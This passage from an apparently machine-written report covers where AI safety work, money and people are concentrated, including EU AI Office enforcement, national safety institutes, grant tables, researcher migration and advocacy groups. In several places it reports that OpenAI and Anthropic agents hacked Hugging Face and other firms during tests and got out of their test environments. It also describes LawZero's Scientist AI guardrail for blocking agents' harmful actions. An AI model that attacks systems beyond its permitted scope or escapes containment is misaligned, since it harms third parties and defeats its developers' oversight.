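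The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it has few people for anything more adversarial. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. If the safety rules cover only 5 to 15 companies, the safety team has between two and eight people for each company. That is enough to read a company's documents carefully, but probably too few to repeat many of its tests.

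SaferAI and other groups wrote to the Commission before the powers took effect, urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and to examine biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a disaster.

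The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluation, so the rule that the drafters had tightened was among the first subjects of enforcement. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

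SaferAI had asked for this, but its letter was probably a minor cause. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and any regulator with new powers would have been under pressure to respond.

Scientists have a more direct route to the AI Office through a panel of 60 independent experts, which had first met by the time enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would be the office's lead scientific adviser. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Bengio belongs to the panel, and the office followed the panel's advice when it questioned Anthropic and OpenAI. If that is right, it is the clearest case here of scientists' advice leading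 to an official act. Bengio and Abate, two of the best-placed advisers, work in Montreal and Oxford, so some of the EU's expertise comes from the hubs.

### Canada: from Mila to a safety institute

Mila's researchers had access to the Canadian government long before Canada had a safety institute. The government made Mila one of three national institutes in its 2017 AI strategy, and Bengio joined its Advisory Council on AI in 2019. In its April 2024 budget, the government promised C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, which it launched that November. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives this sum in American dollars, as $36.5 million.

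Mila's influence is easiest to see in how Canada's AI safety institute spends its money. Part of the safety institute's research goes through CIFAR, the research organisation that also coordinates Mila and the two other national institutes. Catherine Régis, a law professor in Montreal with a post at Mila, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist in Toronto, became the two directors of that programme. Canadian academics therefore help to choose which projects the safety institute funds. That probably makes its agenda more academic than that of the British AISI, which employs its own testers.

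Mila's role in Canada's decision to create an institute is less certain. The government announced the institute five months after the Bletchley summit, when several other countries were doing the same. Japan and South Korea set up institutes without a researcher as prominent in AI safety as Bengio, so Canada might well have followed the British example anyway. Canada has also spent far less, at C$10 million a year, which is roughly a ninth of the British institute's initial budget. The national budget that funded the Canadian institute put C$2.4 billion into AI, mostly for computing power, and the institute received about 2 percent of that.

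Researchers had less success with legislation. The Canadian government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022. Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, supported it publicly and testified before the parliamentary committee that examined it. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when a political crisis unrelated to AI led to the suspension of Parliament, so its failure is weak evidence that politicians ignored him.

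Mila's researchers have some of their strongest influence abroad. Bengio helped write a code in Brussels that the Commission can use to judge companies' conduct, while Canada has no equivalent. He and Tegan Maharaj, also of Mila, were two of the 14 members of the committee in charge of the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*. Sam Ramadori of LawZero, Bengio's safety organisation, and Sami Jawhar of Trajectory Labs in Toronto also contributed. Canada's government paid for much of the research base behind these careers, but it can't direct where the researchers give advice.

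### Singapore: influence through hosting

Singapore has few frontier developers to regulate and a small domestic market, so it has concentrated on bringing together experts from other countries. Its officials and researchers took part in every stage of writing the second *Singapore Consensus*. Bengio and colleagues list three people from Singaporean institutions on the steering committee, including an official from the media and technology regulator. The regulator also provided two of the seven people who coordinated the writing and most of the secretariat.

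A secretariat decides many things without a vote, such as when drafts circulate and how long people have to comment. None of the three lead writers worked in Singapore, which limited the hosts' control over the scientific content, but about a fifth of the roughly 94 named contributors gave Singaporean affiliations. That is a large share for a country of six million people, though local researchers can attend cheaply, and organisers of a London conference would probably invite many British researchers.

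Hosting also gives Singapore access to other governments. Contributors in 2026 included staff of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, the EU AI Office, India's technology ministry, and Chinese state bodies and companies. No contributor listed an American government agency as an employer, although people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft attended. Singapore can consult companies in the hubs without the American government's participation, but it cannot commit that government to anything.

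The companion report on AI agents contains the best evidence that Singapore influenced a text. For each of its ten principles, the report describes how governments approach the subject, naming four jurisdictions: the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. The three besides Singapore are the world's largest economies. Singapore's guidance would be much less likely to appear beside theirs in a report from a meeting in Geneva or San Francisco. Companies that read the report to learn about good practice will find Singapore's rules in it.

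The *Consensus* is not binding. Bengio and colleagues call it a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and they hope only that it will inform research funding. They acknowledge that companies could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. In their view, better research will not be enough without stronger incentives and ways to hold developers to account. A scientific meeting can describe this problem, but changing the incentives takes a regulator or a court. Singapore's influence over other countries' policies therefore depends on whether officials from those countries choose to use the text at home.

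### African countries: a seat without an institute

Segun and colleagues found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in 11 of 41 African countries (26.8 percent). Their data come from the Global Index on Responsible AI and cover November 2021 to November 2023. That period ended in the month of the Bletchley summit, before most of the world's AI safety institutes existed.

The index counted a country as active if there was evidence of at least one government framework, government action or initiative by a group outside government. A university project could therefore put a country among the 11 even if its government had done nothing, so the figure is a generous measure of government activity. The index also leaves out later work, such as the draft policy framework with a section on safety and security that South Africa published in 2024.

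Only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds, and even there the government's part was modest. According to Segun and colleagues, Kenya's digital masterplan calls for a future national AI plan that would make systems safe and secure before wide use. Ghana was drafting a policy, Rwanda had a national policy with ethical and safety precautions, and Morocco's human rights council had published a report on AI and citizenship. These documents show that officials had noticed the problem, but none would enable a government to test a model.

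African countries were better prepared in related areas of law. Segun and colleagues counted 36 of 54 countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Regulators could use these laws against some harms from AI, such as the mishandling of personal data by a company or the cloning of a voice by a criminal. The laws would be little help in deciding whether a new frontier model is safe to release.

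Kenya had a seat in the international network of AI safety institutes even though no African country had such an institute in August 2025. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represented it there. A country can therefore have access to these discussions before it has the staff or computers to run tests itself.

The institute that Segun and colleagues propose would serve the whole continent. It would test models, help governments and regulators, and represent African priorities abroad. Earlier proposals included a safety task force under the African AI Council. One institute for 54 countries makes sense because testing is expensive and Africa hosts less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers. But several governments would have to agree on who pays for it, where it is based and whose risks take priority, while the British government could decide these questions alone for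 its own institute.

Some of the wider plan already has official support. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy calls for an annual conference, common technical standards on safety, and an expert group on AI and peace, which the Union has since appointed. This is influence on the text of a policy, but national governments still have to adopt and pay for most of the strategy.

The documented changes since August 2025 are mostly in participation, such as African contributions to the network's multilingual tests and to the second *Singapore Consensus*. However, only one of the African agenda's 25 authors contributed to the second *Consensus*, and Kenya was still the network's only African member in 2026. The training places that China has promised developing countries could produce staff for an African institute, but until one exists, many of the people trained will have to look for testing jobs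 abroad. Segun and colleagues already attribute much of the work on African AI safety to experts in the diaspora and to groups outside government.

### Global Majority countries in international bodies

Some researchers use the term "Global Majority" for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions that have been economically marginalised. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) review these countries' part in international agreements and meetings, with examples in which their access varied greatly. They argue that inclusion should mean a role in starting an agreement, not just an invitation to sign a finished text.

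| Body or agreement | How Global Majority countries took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate and draft it | None had signed by July 2025 |
| OECD AI principles (2019) | Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are members | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay follow the principles without being members |
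| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | Many are among UNESCO's 194 member states | Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted its ten principles in their 2023 Santiago Declaration |
| Commonwealth AI consortium (2023) | Rwanda leads it, with governments mainly from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean | Training courses and working groups |
| Africa Declaration on AI (2025) | Rwanda hosted the summit that produced it | 49 of 55 African Union members endorsed it |

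The Council of Europe convention is the only binding treaty in the table. Countries outside Europe may sign it, but by July 2025 no Latin American country had done so, including the five whose governments had access to the negotiations. Those five may have disliked the final terms or been slow to act, as ratifying a treaty often takes years.

UNESCO's recommendation spread much more widely, probably because governments can adopt principles without changing their laws. Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted all ten principles, whereas the African Union's strategy sets its own categories of risk, including environmental harm and threats to African values. Neither has a direct equivalent in the EU's tiers of risk. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental category to pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, mostly caused by foreign companies. Local experience changed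 the official text in this case, where African governments controlled the drafting.

However, more African leadership does not necessarily mean more attention to AI safety. Segun and colleagues note that the Africa Declaration contains little on the subject. The theme of the summit that produced it was employment and economic opportunity, and the declaration came with a proposed $60 billion fund for new companies and infrastructure. Governments that urgently need jobs and electricity may use their influence mainly to obtain investment.

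Okolo and Raji recommend regional centres of expertise, travel money for delegates and leadership positions that rotate between countries. Travel money would improve access quickly and cheaply. Rotating leadership is more likely to affect what an agreement contains, because the chair controls the agenda and the first draft, as Singapore has shown with its scientific meetings. It is also harder to obtain, because the countries that now lead would have to share those positions.

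### Who decides about frontier models?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters much, because American companies develop most of the leading closed models and their executives decide when to train and release them. Okolo and Raji similarly argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Baidu set standards in practice that other countries then have to follow. On this view, a researcher who advises officials in Nairobi, Ottawa or even Brussels is advising people who do not make the important decisions.

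A common argument is that a government can control what companies sell in its market, wherever they are based. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that the AI Office's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and that it can fine a company just for refusing to provide information. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the first requests for information also went to Chinese companies. Releasing a model's parameters openly does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties.

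The European rules have led companies to change some of their public commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, and Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, as Soares reported. Meta did not sign but is still subject to the Act, so its refusal affects how it must prove compliance more than what it must do.

The reply is weaker for decisions that companies make before a model goes on sale. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 after their agents hacked other firms. Both companies had earlier admitted that their software unexpectedly attacked other businesses during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on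 the market, which would exclude the tests.

A Commission official said in Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing phase itself, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. A court may eventually have to decide whether this interpretation is right. If it is, companies have a legal reason to contain their test systems properly, but the EU still has no say over an American company's decision to train a more powerful model or use it internally.

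Enforcement also carries political risks. After the Commission in 2026 announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Even with a strong legal case, the AI Office could hesitate to fine OpenAI if doing so would harm European exporters. By October it had not announced that any of the companies it had questioned had breached the Act, and the requests for information did not imply a breach.

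The European Union can influence decisions about models built in the United States because it regulates their sale in Europe. Its AI Office can demand access to a model, require changes and, in serious cases, take it off a market of about 450 million people. A company could refuse and leave, but it would lose a great deal of revenue. A change to one paragraph of the European code can therefore matter more to a developer in California than a whole report from a country with no such law.

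Few other governments could make the same threat. A developer would lose relatively little by withdrawing from Singapore or Kenya, and a small country that needs the technology might suffer more than the company. Some governments are still writing laws on the same principle. Okolo and Raji describe bills in Chile and Mexico that would apply to AI systems operated from abroad. A group such as the African Union could make a more credible threat if its members acted together, but it has no common law on AI to enforce.

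People in these countries may also benefit from European rules without having any say in them. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, a safeguard it adds to comply with EU rules will also protect users in Lagos. But the company could limit the change to its European version, or test it only in European languages. Critics whom Okolo and Raji cite warn that when governments copy EU law, it may not suit local conditions and is often designed for a regulator with far more staff than theirs.

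## Grant records and moves: how money and careers tie outside groups to the hubs

Philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few donors, and most of it probably goes to groups in the United States. In one 2025 funding round with a public list of recipients, groups clearly based outside the United States and the United Kingdom received 8 percent of the money. Governments partly offset this by funding researchers in their own countries. Researchers also move to the hubs for training and jobs. Organisations that have moved there mostly kept their research questions, although they sometimes added others under the influence of their new neighbours.

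### The largest donors

Manifund, an online platform for public grant proposals, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) how much each large funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and will give in 2026. The figures below come from the 1 November edition.

| Funder | Base | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | San Francisco | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | San Francisco | None | $250 million |
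| Longview Philanthropy | United Kingdom and United States | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Switzerland | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | United Kingdom and Sweden | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No fixed base; main donor Estonian | $35 million | $64 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin | No figure | About $10 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about 72 percent of the 2025 total for all the funders that Manifund lists. Its share is expected to fall to 54 percent in 2026, even as its giving more than doubles. Both shares are rough because some money passes from one listed funder to another and is counted twice.

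The funders are also less independent of each other than they appear in the table. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also funds $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. A group that Coefficient turns down can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where different people will judge its application, but the money may still come from Moskovitz.

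The funders' own pages support some of these figures better than others. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and the training of new people, up from $168 million in 2024. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks.

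The $1 billion estimate for 2026 looks sound, since Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit more than that and committed $352 million in August alone. But in March, Coefficient Giving warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. If a funder can misjudge its own spending this badly within six months, outsiders' forecasts for the smaller funders deserve little confidence.

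Longview Philanthropy (2025) said it had directed more than $50 million that year, including money for work on nuclear weapons. The $200 million expected for 2026 comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its causes, which include animal welfare. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation promises at least $1 billion within a year for health, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes. By November the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants, so the $250 million figure is mostly a guess.

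### What a grant across a border requires

Few of these funders formally exclude foreign applicants. According to a machine-written summary of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, the call had no geographic restrictions, but charities outside the United States might need extra checks.

American tax law is the main reason for such checks. A private foundation that wants to fund a foreign group can get professional advice that the group is equivalent to an American public charity. Otherwise the foundation has to investigate the group first, sign an agreement on how the group will use the money, collect regular reports on the spending and declare the grant to the tax authorities. If it skips these steps, it can owe a tax of 20 percent of the grant. Individual American donors usually get no tax deduction for a gift made directly to a foreign charity.

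These costs barely depend on the size of the grant, so they are proportionally largest for small grants. If the checks cost $10,000, they would add 5 percent to a grant of $200,000, the bottom of the usual range in Coefficient's call, but almost nothing to the $70 million or more that Coefficient recently recommended for Redwood Research in Berkeley.

Staff time is probably a bigger constraint than legal fees. Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff is the main limit on its grantmaking, and writes in its letter that helping to create a new grantee initially takes far more work per dollar. Funding a small group in another legal system takes a lot of staff time and legal fees.

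Many groups use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives a grant on a project's behalf and usually keeps a percentage. The ILINA Program in Kenya received its 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund through a charity in Berkeley. This means less work for the donor, but anyone who sorted grants by the location of the recipient's bank account would count ILINA's as a grant to an American organisation.

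The recipient's government may also have rules. Indian non-profits need official permission to accept foreign donations, and a foreign non-profit working in China must register an office there or work through a Chinese partner. Some funders add political limits. Granted AI (2026), a service that lists grants, reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round was open worldwide, "excluding adversarial nations". If that is accurate, Chinese groups probably could not have applied.

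### Where one fund's money went

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) is a convenient sample because one table lists all 88 grants, which total $34.33 million. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who co-founded Skype. Twelve evaluators advised him in three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness.

The count below assigns each grant to the country where the funded group is mainly based, regardless of which charity received the money. Groups that work across borders, or whose main base is hard to establish, are in a separate row. The sums are recommended amounts, and about $9.7 million of the total depended on the groups raising matching donations.

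| Main seat | Grants | Sum | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | $22.37 million | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| United Kingdom | 9 | $2.91 million | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| Other countries | 10 | $2.74 million | 11.4% | 8.0% |
| No clear single seat | 25 | $6.31 million | 28.4% | 18.4% |

Six of the ten outside recipients are in continental Europe: ACS and the education group FABRIC in the Czech Republic, SaferAI in France, the whistleblower-support group OAISIS in Germany, the Legal Safety Lab in the Netherlands, and the Simon Institute in Switzerland. The other four are ILINA, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, ALTER in Israel and a research group at the University of Toronto. None is in China, Australia or Latin America. Outside grants averaged $274,000, compared with $508,000 for American recipients.

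The 8 percent is a low estimate. Counting every group without a clear headquarters as outside the two countries would raise the share to 26 percent, but several of those groups have staff in Berkeley or London. The largest uncertain case is a $1.5 million grant for SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that screens orders for synthetic DNA and received the money through an American charity. Counting it as Swiss would raise the outside share to 12 percent, though SecureDNA works on biosecurity. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of the round went to AI, and the ten outside grants would be at most 9 percent of that.

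Evaluators on the Main track directed 8.3 percent of its money to the ten outside groups, compared with 8.4 percent on the Freedom track and 7.2 percent on the Fairness track. These shares are surprisingly similar given the evaluators' different priorities, and a track about fairness might have been expected to favour poorer countries. The similarity may reflect who applied, but the fund doesn't list rejected applications alongside its grants, so the table cannot show whether outside groups applied less often or failed more often.

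Tallinn's funding did not stay near his home country. The Berlin-based GTR fund also supports groups abroad, including Apollo Research in London, as well as two German groups. A donor's strategy seems to affect where money goes more than the donor's location does. Manifund describes Astralis as focused on Europe and on safety work and cooperation in Asia, including China. If Astralis reaches its target of $100 million this year, it could change where funding goes far more than any choice Tallinn's evaluators made in 2025. Two of its named grantees, the Simon Institute and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, were also among the ten recipients above, so a few established outside groups may attract much of the new money.

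The sample covers one fund in one year, so it cannot represent Coefficient, which gave about twelve times as much. Coefficient's biggest recent grants seem no more geographically spread. Besides Redwood, they include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, an American research group, and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the British AISI.

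### Public money and its conditions

AI Forge, a joint programme of two American agencies, is accepting proposals from American universities for work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, with awards of about $1.5 million. Canada, the European Union, China and Singapore have their own programmes, whose research topics usually reflect some task of government.

The Canadian safety institute's research programme at CIFAR supports academics working on a wide range of technical problems. It has also funded teams studying AI-generated evidence in courts and bias against dialects of English. A government that runs courts is naturally concerned with them, while a Californian foundation that worries mainly about loss of control would be less likely to choose the subject. The institute's budget is about US$7.3 million a year, some 70 times the US$101,000 that Tallinn's round gave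 to Toronto.

In 2025 the EU's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with its new duties. The work covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, wider social risks, and software for testing agents. Nearly all of these subjects are familiar in Berkeley, but the AI Office wanted methods it could use to enforce a law. The EU's research budget also supports ELSA, a network of universities and companies coordinated from Germany, which studies guarantees of robustness, privacy in machine learning, and human control over automated decisions.

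In 2022 Singapore announced S$50 million for a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, to work on subjects such as sharing data without exposing private information. Two years later it designated the centre as its AI safety institute, so some of the institute's agenda predates the international interest in frontier models.

Chinese public money is the hardest to trace because much of it reaches safety research through the general budgets of state-backed bodies such as Shanghai AI Lab. The National Natural Science Foundation of China has also invited proposals on generative AI, including work on aligning models with human values and safety requirements. A Chinese grant for research on values can cover both the alignment problem as researchers in London understand it and compliance with state content rules.

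These programmes overlap with the hubs in their core technical work. Public money seems to shape their more peripheral work, through the courts, regulators and older research centres that each government already has. This influence is modest but easier to attribute to location than anything in the philanthropic records, because a Canadian programme would probably not study evidence in Canadian courts if it were based elsewhere.

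### LawZero and its founder's agenda

LawZero in Montreal has a well-known founder, large donors and a distinctive research programme, so it is useful for comparing the possible causes of an agenda. Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million, roughly four times the Canadian safety institute's annual budget. The first donors included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. All of these except Tallinn are American. LawZero is legally and physically Canadian, but its first money came from the same circle of donors that supports groups in Berkeley.

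LawZero's main project is Scientist AI. Unlike the agents that the leading companies are building, Scientist AI would only try to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, and it would have no goals of its own. LawZero hopes to use it as a guardrail around other systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

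Two doubts about the project do not depend on where it is based. A system that can predict a dangerous agent well might need abilities that make it dangerous too, or could become an agent if someone connected it to the right tools. The project would also need companies to accept a guardrail that sometimes stopped their products from doing what customers wanted.

This agenda probably came from LawZero's founder, Bengio, who proposed "AI scientists" of this kind in a May 2023 essay, two years before LawZero opened. He and several colleagues set out the argument at length in February 2025. The donors therefore did not supply the central idea, but they made it possible to test it at scale. They may have chosen Bengio because they already agreed with him.

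Bengio's location in Montreal explains much less about his agenda. He had worked there for about 30 years before he made catastrophic risk his main public concern in 2023. He changed his mind largely because of the progress of language models, including those built in San Francisco. In 2024 he also wrote with British and American researchers about AI systems with provable safety guarantees. Shared science therefore helped to form his agenda, but many other scientists saw the same progress and did not propose Scientist AI.

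Montreal helped Bengio in practical ways. He could recruit from Mila, the institute he had built up, and did not need to move his laboratory to be near donors who already knew him. A less famous researcher in Montreal could not count on that. A change of main donor would better test funders' influence. If LawZero kept working on Scientist AI after its first donors left, that would further strengthen the case that Bengio, rather than his funders, sets its agenda.

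### Researchers who leave

There seems to be no good count of AI safety researchers who move between countries. The closest evidence is an old survey of AI researchers in general. Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, asked people who had published at two leading conferences where they might move within three years. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered.

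Among respondents living elsewhere, 58 percent saw a greater than one-in-four chance of moving to the United States, compared with 35 percent for the United Kingdom, 28 percent for Canada and 10 percent for China. These figures measure attraction more than migration, because people can see a one-in-four chance of moving without planning to move. About half of the respondents who had taken their first degree in China might move there, compared with around 5 percent of the others.

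Zwetsloot and colleagues found that professional opportunities mattered to 91 percent of respondents when they considered a move, more than lifestyle, politics or personal relations. Priorities differed by region, and respondents in Asia were less likely to mention politics or personal relations, but professional opportunities came first in every region, which favours cities with many employers. Visas were an obstacle to moving to the United States, the country that most people wanted to reach. Nearly 70 percent of researchers there called immigration problems a serious difficulty for the country's AI research, compared with 44 percent in the United Kingdom and 29 percent in Canada.

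Training programmes offer these opportunities early in a career. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI that grew out of FHI in Oxford, runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 18,000 applications and 81 fellows, though the director's introduction gives the number of fellows as 74. Either way, fewer than one applicant in 200 got a place. A year after finishing, about 60 percent of alumni were in longer-term AI governance jobs. Recent fellows have joined organisations including the British AISI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

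MATS in Berkeley runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each. According to the Coefficient Giving letter, it admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security. Because a place on a programme in a hub often leads to a career in the field, an ambitious graduate in Manila or Accra has a strong reason to apply. The figures do not include how many participants came from abroad or later went home.

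Remote training exists, but on a smaller scale. In 2025, 16 people completed GovAI's part-time online course, about a fifth of the number who came to its offices as fellows. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and gives them small grants, accepts applications online but brings would-be founders to San Francisco for an expenses-paid week. Such funding can support people in their own countries, but it can also pay for the first trip that leads them to move away.

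### Organisations that moved

The Center on Long-Term Risk was founded in Switzerland in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, to study how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale in the distant future. It later worked from Berlin, then moved to London and took its present name in 2020. It was recommended for $200,000 in Jaan Tallinn's 2025 funding round.

The institute's agenda changed most clearly before it moved to London. In December 2019, while still in Berlin, it published a research programme on conflict and cooperation between advanced AI systems. One question was why two AI systems bargaining for different owners might carry out threats that left both worse off. The group continued this work in London and later ran more experiments on language models, as did safety researchers in many other places. It remained concerned with extreme suffering in all three countries.

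The centre's purpose therefore owes more to its founders than to any of its cities. Macroscopic, the Swiss non-profit in the table of donors, reinforced that purpose as a funder, since it also supports work on cooperation between advanced AI systems. The two organisations shared an outlook because some of Macroscopic's founders had helped to build the centre.

GovAI's recent changes are stronger evidence that location affects agendas, though both of its main cities are hubs. It moved its British office from Oxford to central London in April 2025 and held its first Washington fellowship that October. That year, under the same director, Ben Garfinkel, it also expanded its research on American policy, including work on how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs and whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States.

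These subjects suit an audience in Washington much better than one in Oxford. But GovAI opened a programme in Washington partly because it wanted to inform American policy, so its agenda influenced its location as well as the reverse. The new location seems to have added questions without removing the old ones, as GovAI continued its earlier work on how companies manage risk. One of its researchers was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice, so a British organisation could contribute to EU policy without moving to Brussels.

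BlueDot is harder to interpret. It began in London in 2022 as a training organisation, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025, and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. That year it also started making grants on a large scale, and in September it took over a Coefficient programme for people changing careers. Because this new activity followed both the grant and the move, its timing doesn't show how much influence came from the funder and how much from the city.

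Some groups move away from the hubs, as the Krueger lab did when it left Cambridge for Mila. Local events can disrupt the agendas of groups that stay where they are. ALTER (2026) reports that much of its work on updating Israel's biological risk laws is on hold because of the war. An alignment theorist in Tel Aviv could continue the same research in London, but work advising one government is tied to that country.

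### Should the field stay concentrated?

Access to mentors is the best reason to concentrate researchers in a few hubs. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. If senior researchers already live in Berkeley and London, sending students to them is faster than developing equally good mentors in ten other cities.

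Hiring also works better among people who know each other. Organisations that cannot spare time for supervision are afraid of choosing badly, and interviewees in the MATS Research study trusted direct experience of working with a candidate more than job interviews or publications. One complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. A recommendation from a known safety researcher therefore counts for more than one from an unfamiliar department in Nairobi. The findings imply a large advantage for anyone who has already worked in a hub, although the study was not about geography.

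Quick funding depends less on being near a hub. Coefficient Giving first spoke with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days before approving $10 million to help him start an institute. Tsimerman built his career in Toronto, but he had also won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A few people can rely on their reputation instead of their location, but others may have to rely on open calls, such as the GTR fund's, which aims to give every applicant a first response within 21 days.

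Hubs are also expensive. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, of which about 20 percent, or $2.4 million, went on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. That is only a little less than the $2.74 million that Tallinn's round recommended for all ten outside groups together. An office near ministers and AI companies may be worth the price, but the same money could support several small organisations elsewhere.

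Critics of concentration worry most about lost local capacity. When a trained researcher leaves Kenya for London, the field may gain while Kenya still has nobody who can test a model in Kiswahili or advise its regulator. Defenders can answer that the researcher would have had few jobs at home. Both points may be true for years, because the lack of employers drives candidates away, and without candidates no employers will open there.

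MATS suggests that a modest grant can break this circle. In 2019, Coefficient made its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became MATS, then a side project of people linked to Stanford. The programme had no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five fellows. ILINA's recommended grant in 2025 was larger, at $369,000. Money alone won't reproduce the result, because the early MATS had dozens of possible mentors and employers nearby, but starting small is a poor reason to dismiss a programme in Nairobi.

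Uniform views in the hubs are harder to demonstrate. Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all support both GovAI and MATS, and employers rely on one another's recommendations. A researcher with an unusual idea may therefore find that everyone who could hire, fund or recommend them has similar doubts about it. Yet people in the hubs also disagree sharply, from those at MIRI, which wants AI development to halt, to researchers at the companies developing it.

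The strongest evidence of narrowing is the type of researcher employers want. MATS Research found that technical organisations currently prefer people who can run experiments quickly within an existing agenda. Most of these organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. If they are right, the present system is best at producing the skills that will lose value soonest, and groups that developed their ideas outside the hubs could become more useful to them.

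Whether moving to a hub does more good than harm probably depends on the work. Young researchers in interpretability gain a lot from working beside a mentor, and their results are equally useful everywhere. Tests in local languages and advice to a particular government lose much of their value when the people who could provide them emigrate. GovAI has recently built a database of its alumni's careers. If it published where fellows lived before the programme and where they worked five years later, other governments could judge whether it was training people for their countries or recruiting people away from them.

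## Where campaigns are based, compared with research

Campaigning, like advising a government, is hard to do from another country. In the only staff count that covers both campaigning and technical research, groups based outside the United States and the United Kingdom have about a third of the advocacy staff but only 5 to 15 percent of the technical staff. Most of that difference comes from one organisation, PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands. Campaigners' demands vary less than their locations, partly because a few groups write the demands and take them to other countries.

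### The main groups and their branches

The staff figures below are full-time equivalents from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimated them roughly from websites.

| Group | Origin | Present seat | Staff | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Utrecht, 2023 | Netherlands, with national groups | 20 | Governments, summits, AI companies |
| ControlAI | United Kingdom, 2023 | United Kingdom, with staff in Canada, Germany and the United States | 10 | Legislators |
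| Future of Life Institute | United States, 2014 | United States | 10 | Governments, AI companies |
| The Future Society | United States, 2014 | United States and Europe | 18 | Governments, international bodies |
| CeSIA | France, 2024 | Paris | 5 | French and international institutions |
| Encode | United States, 2020 | United States | 7 | American legislators |
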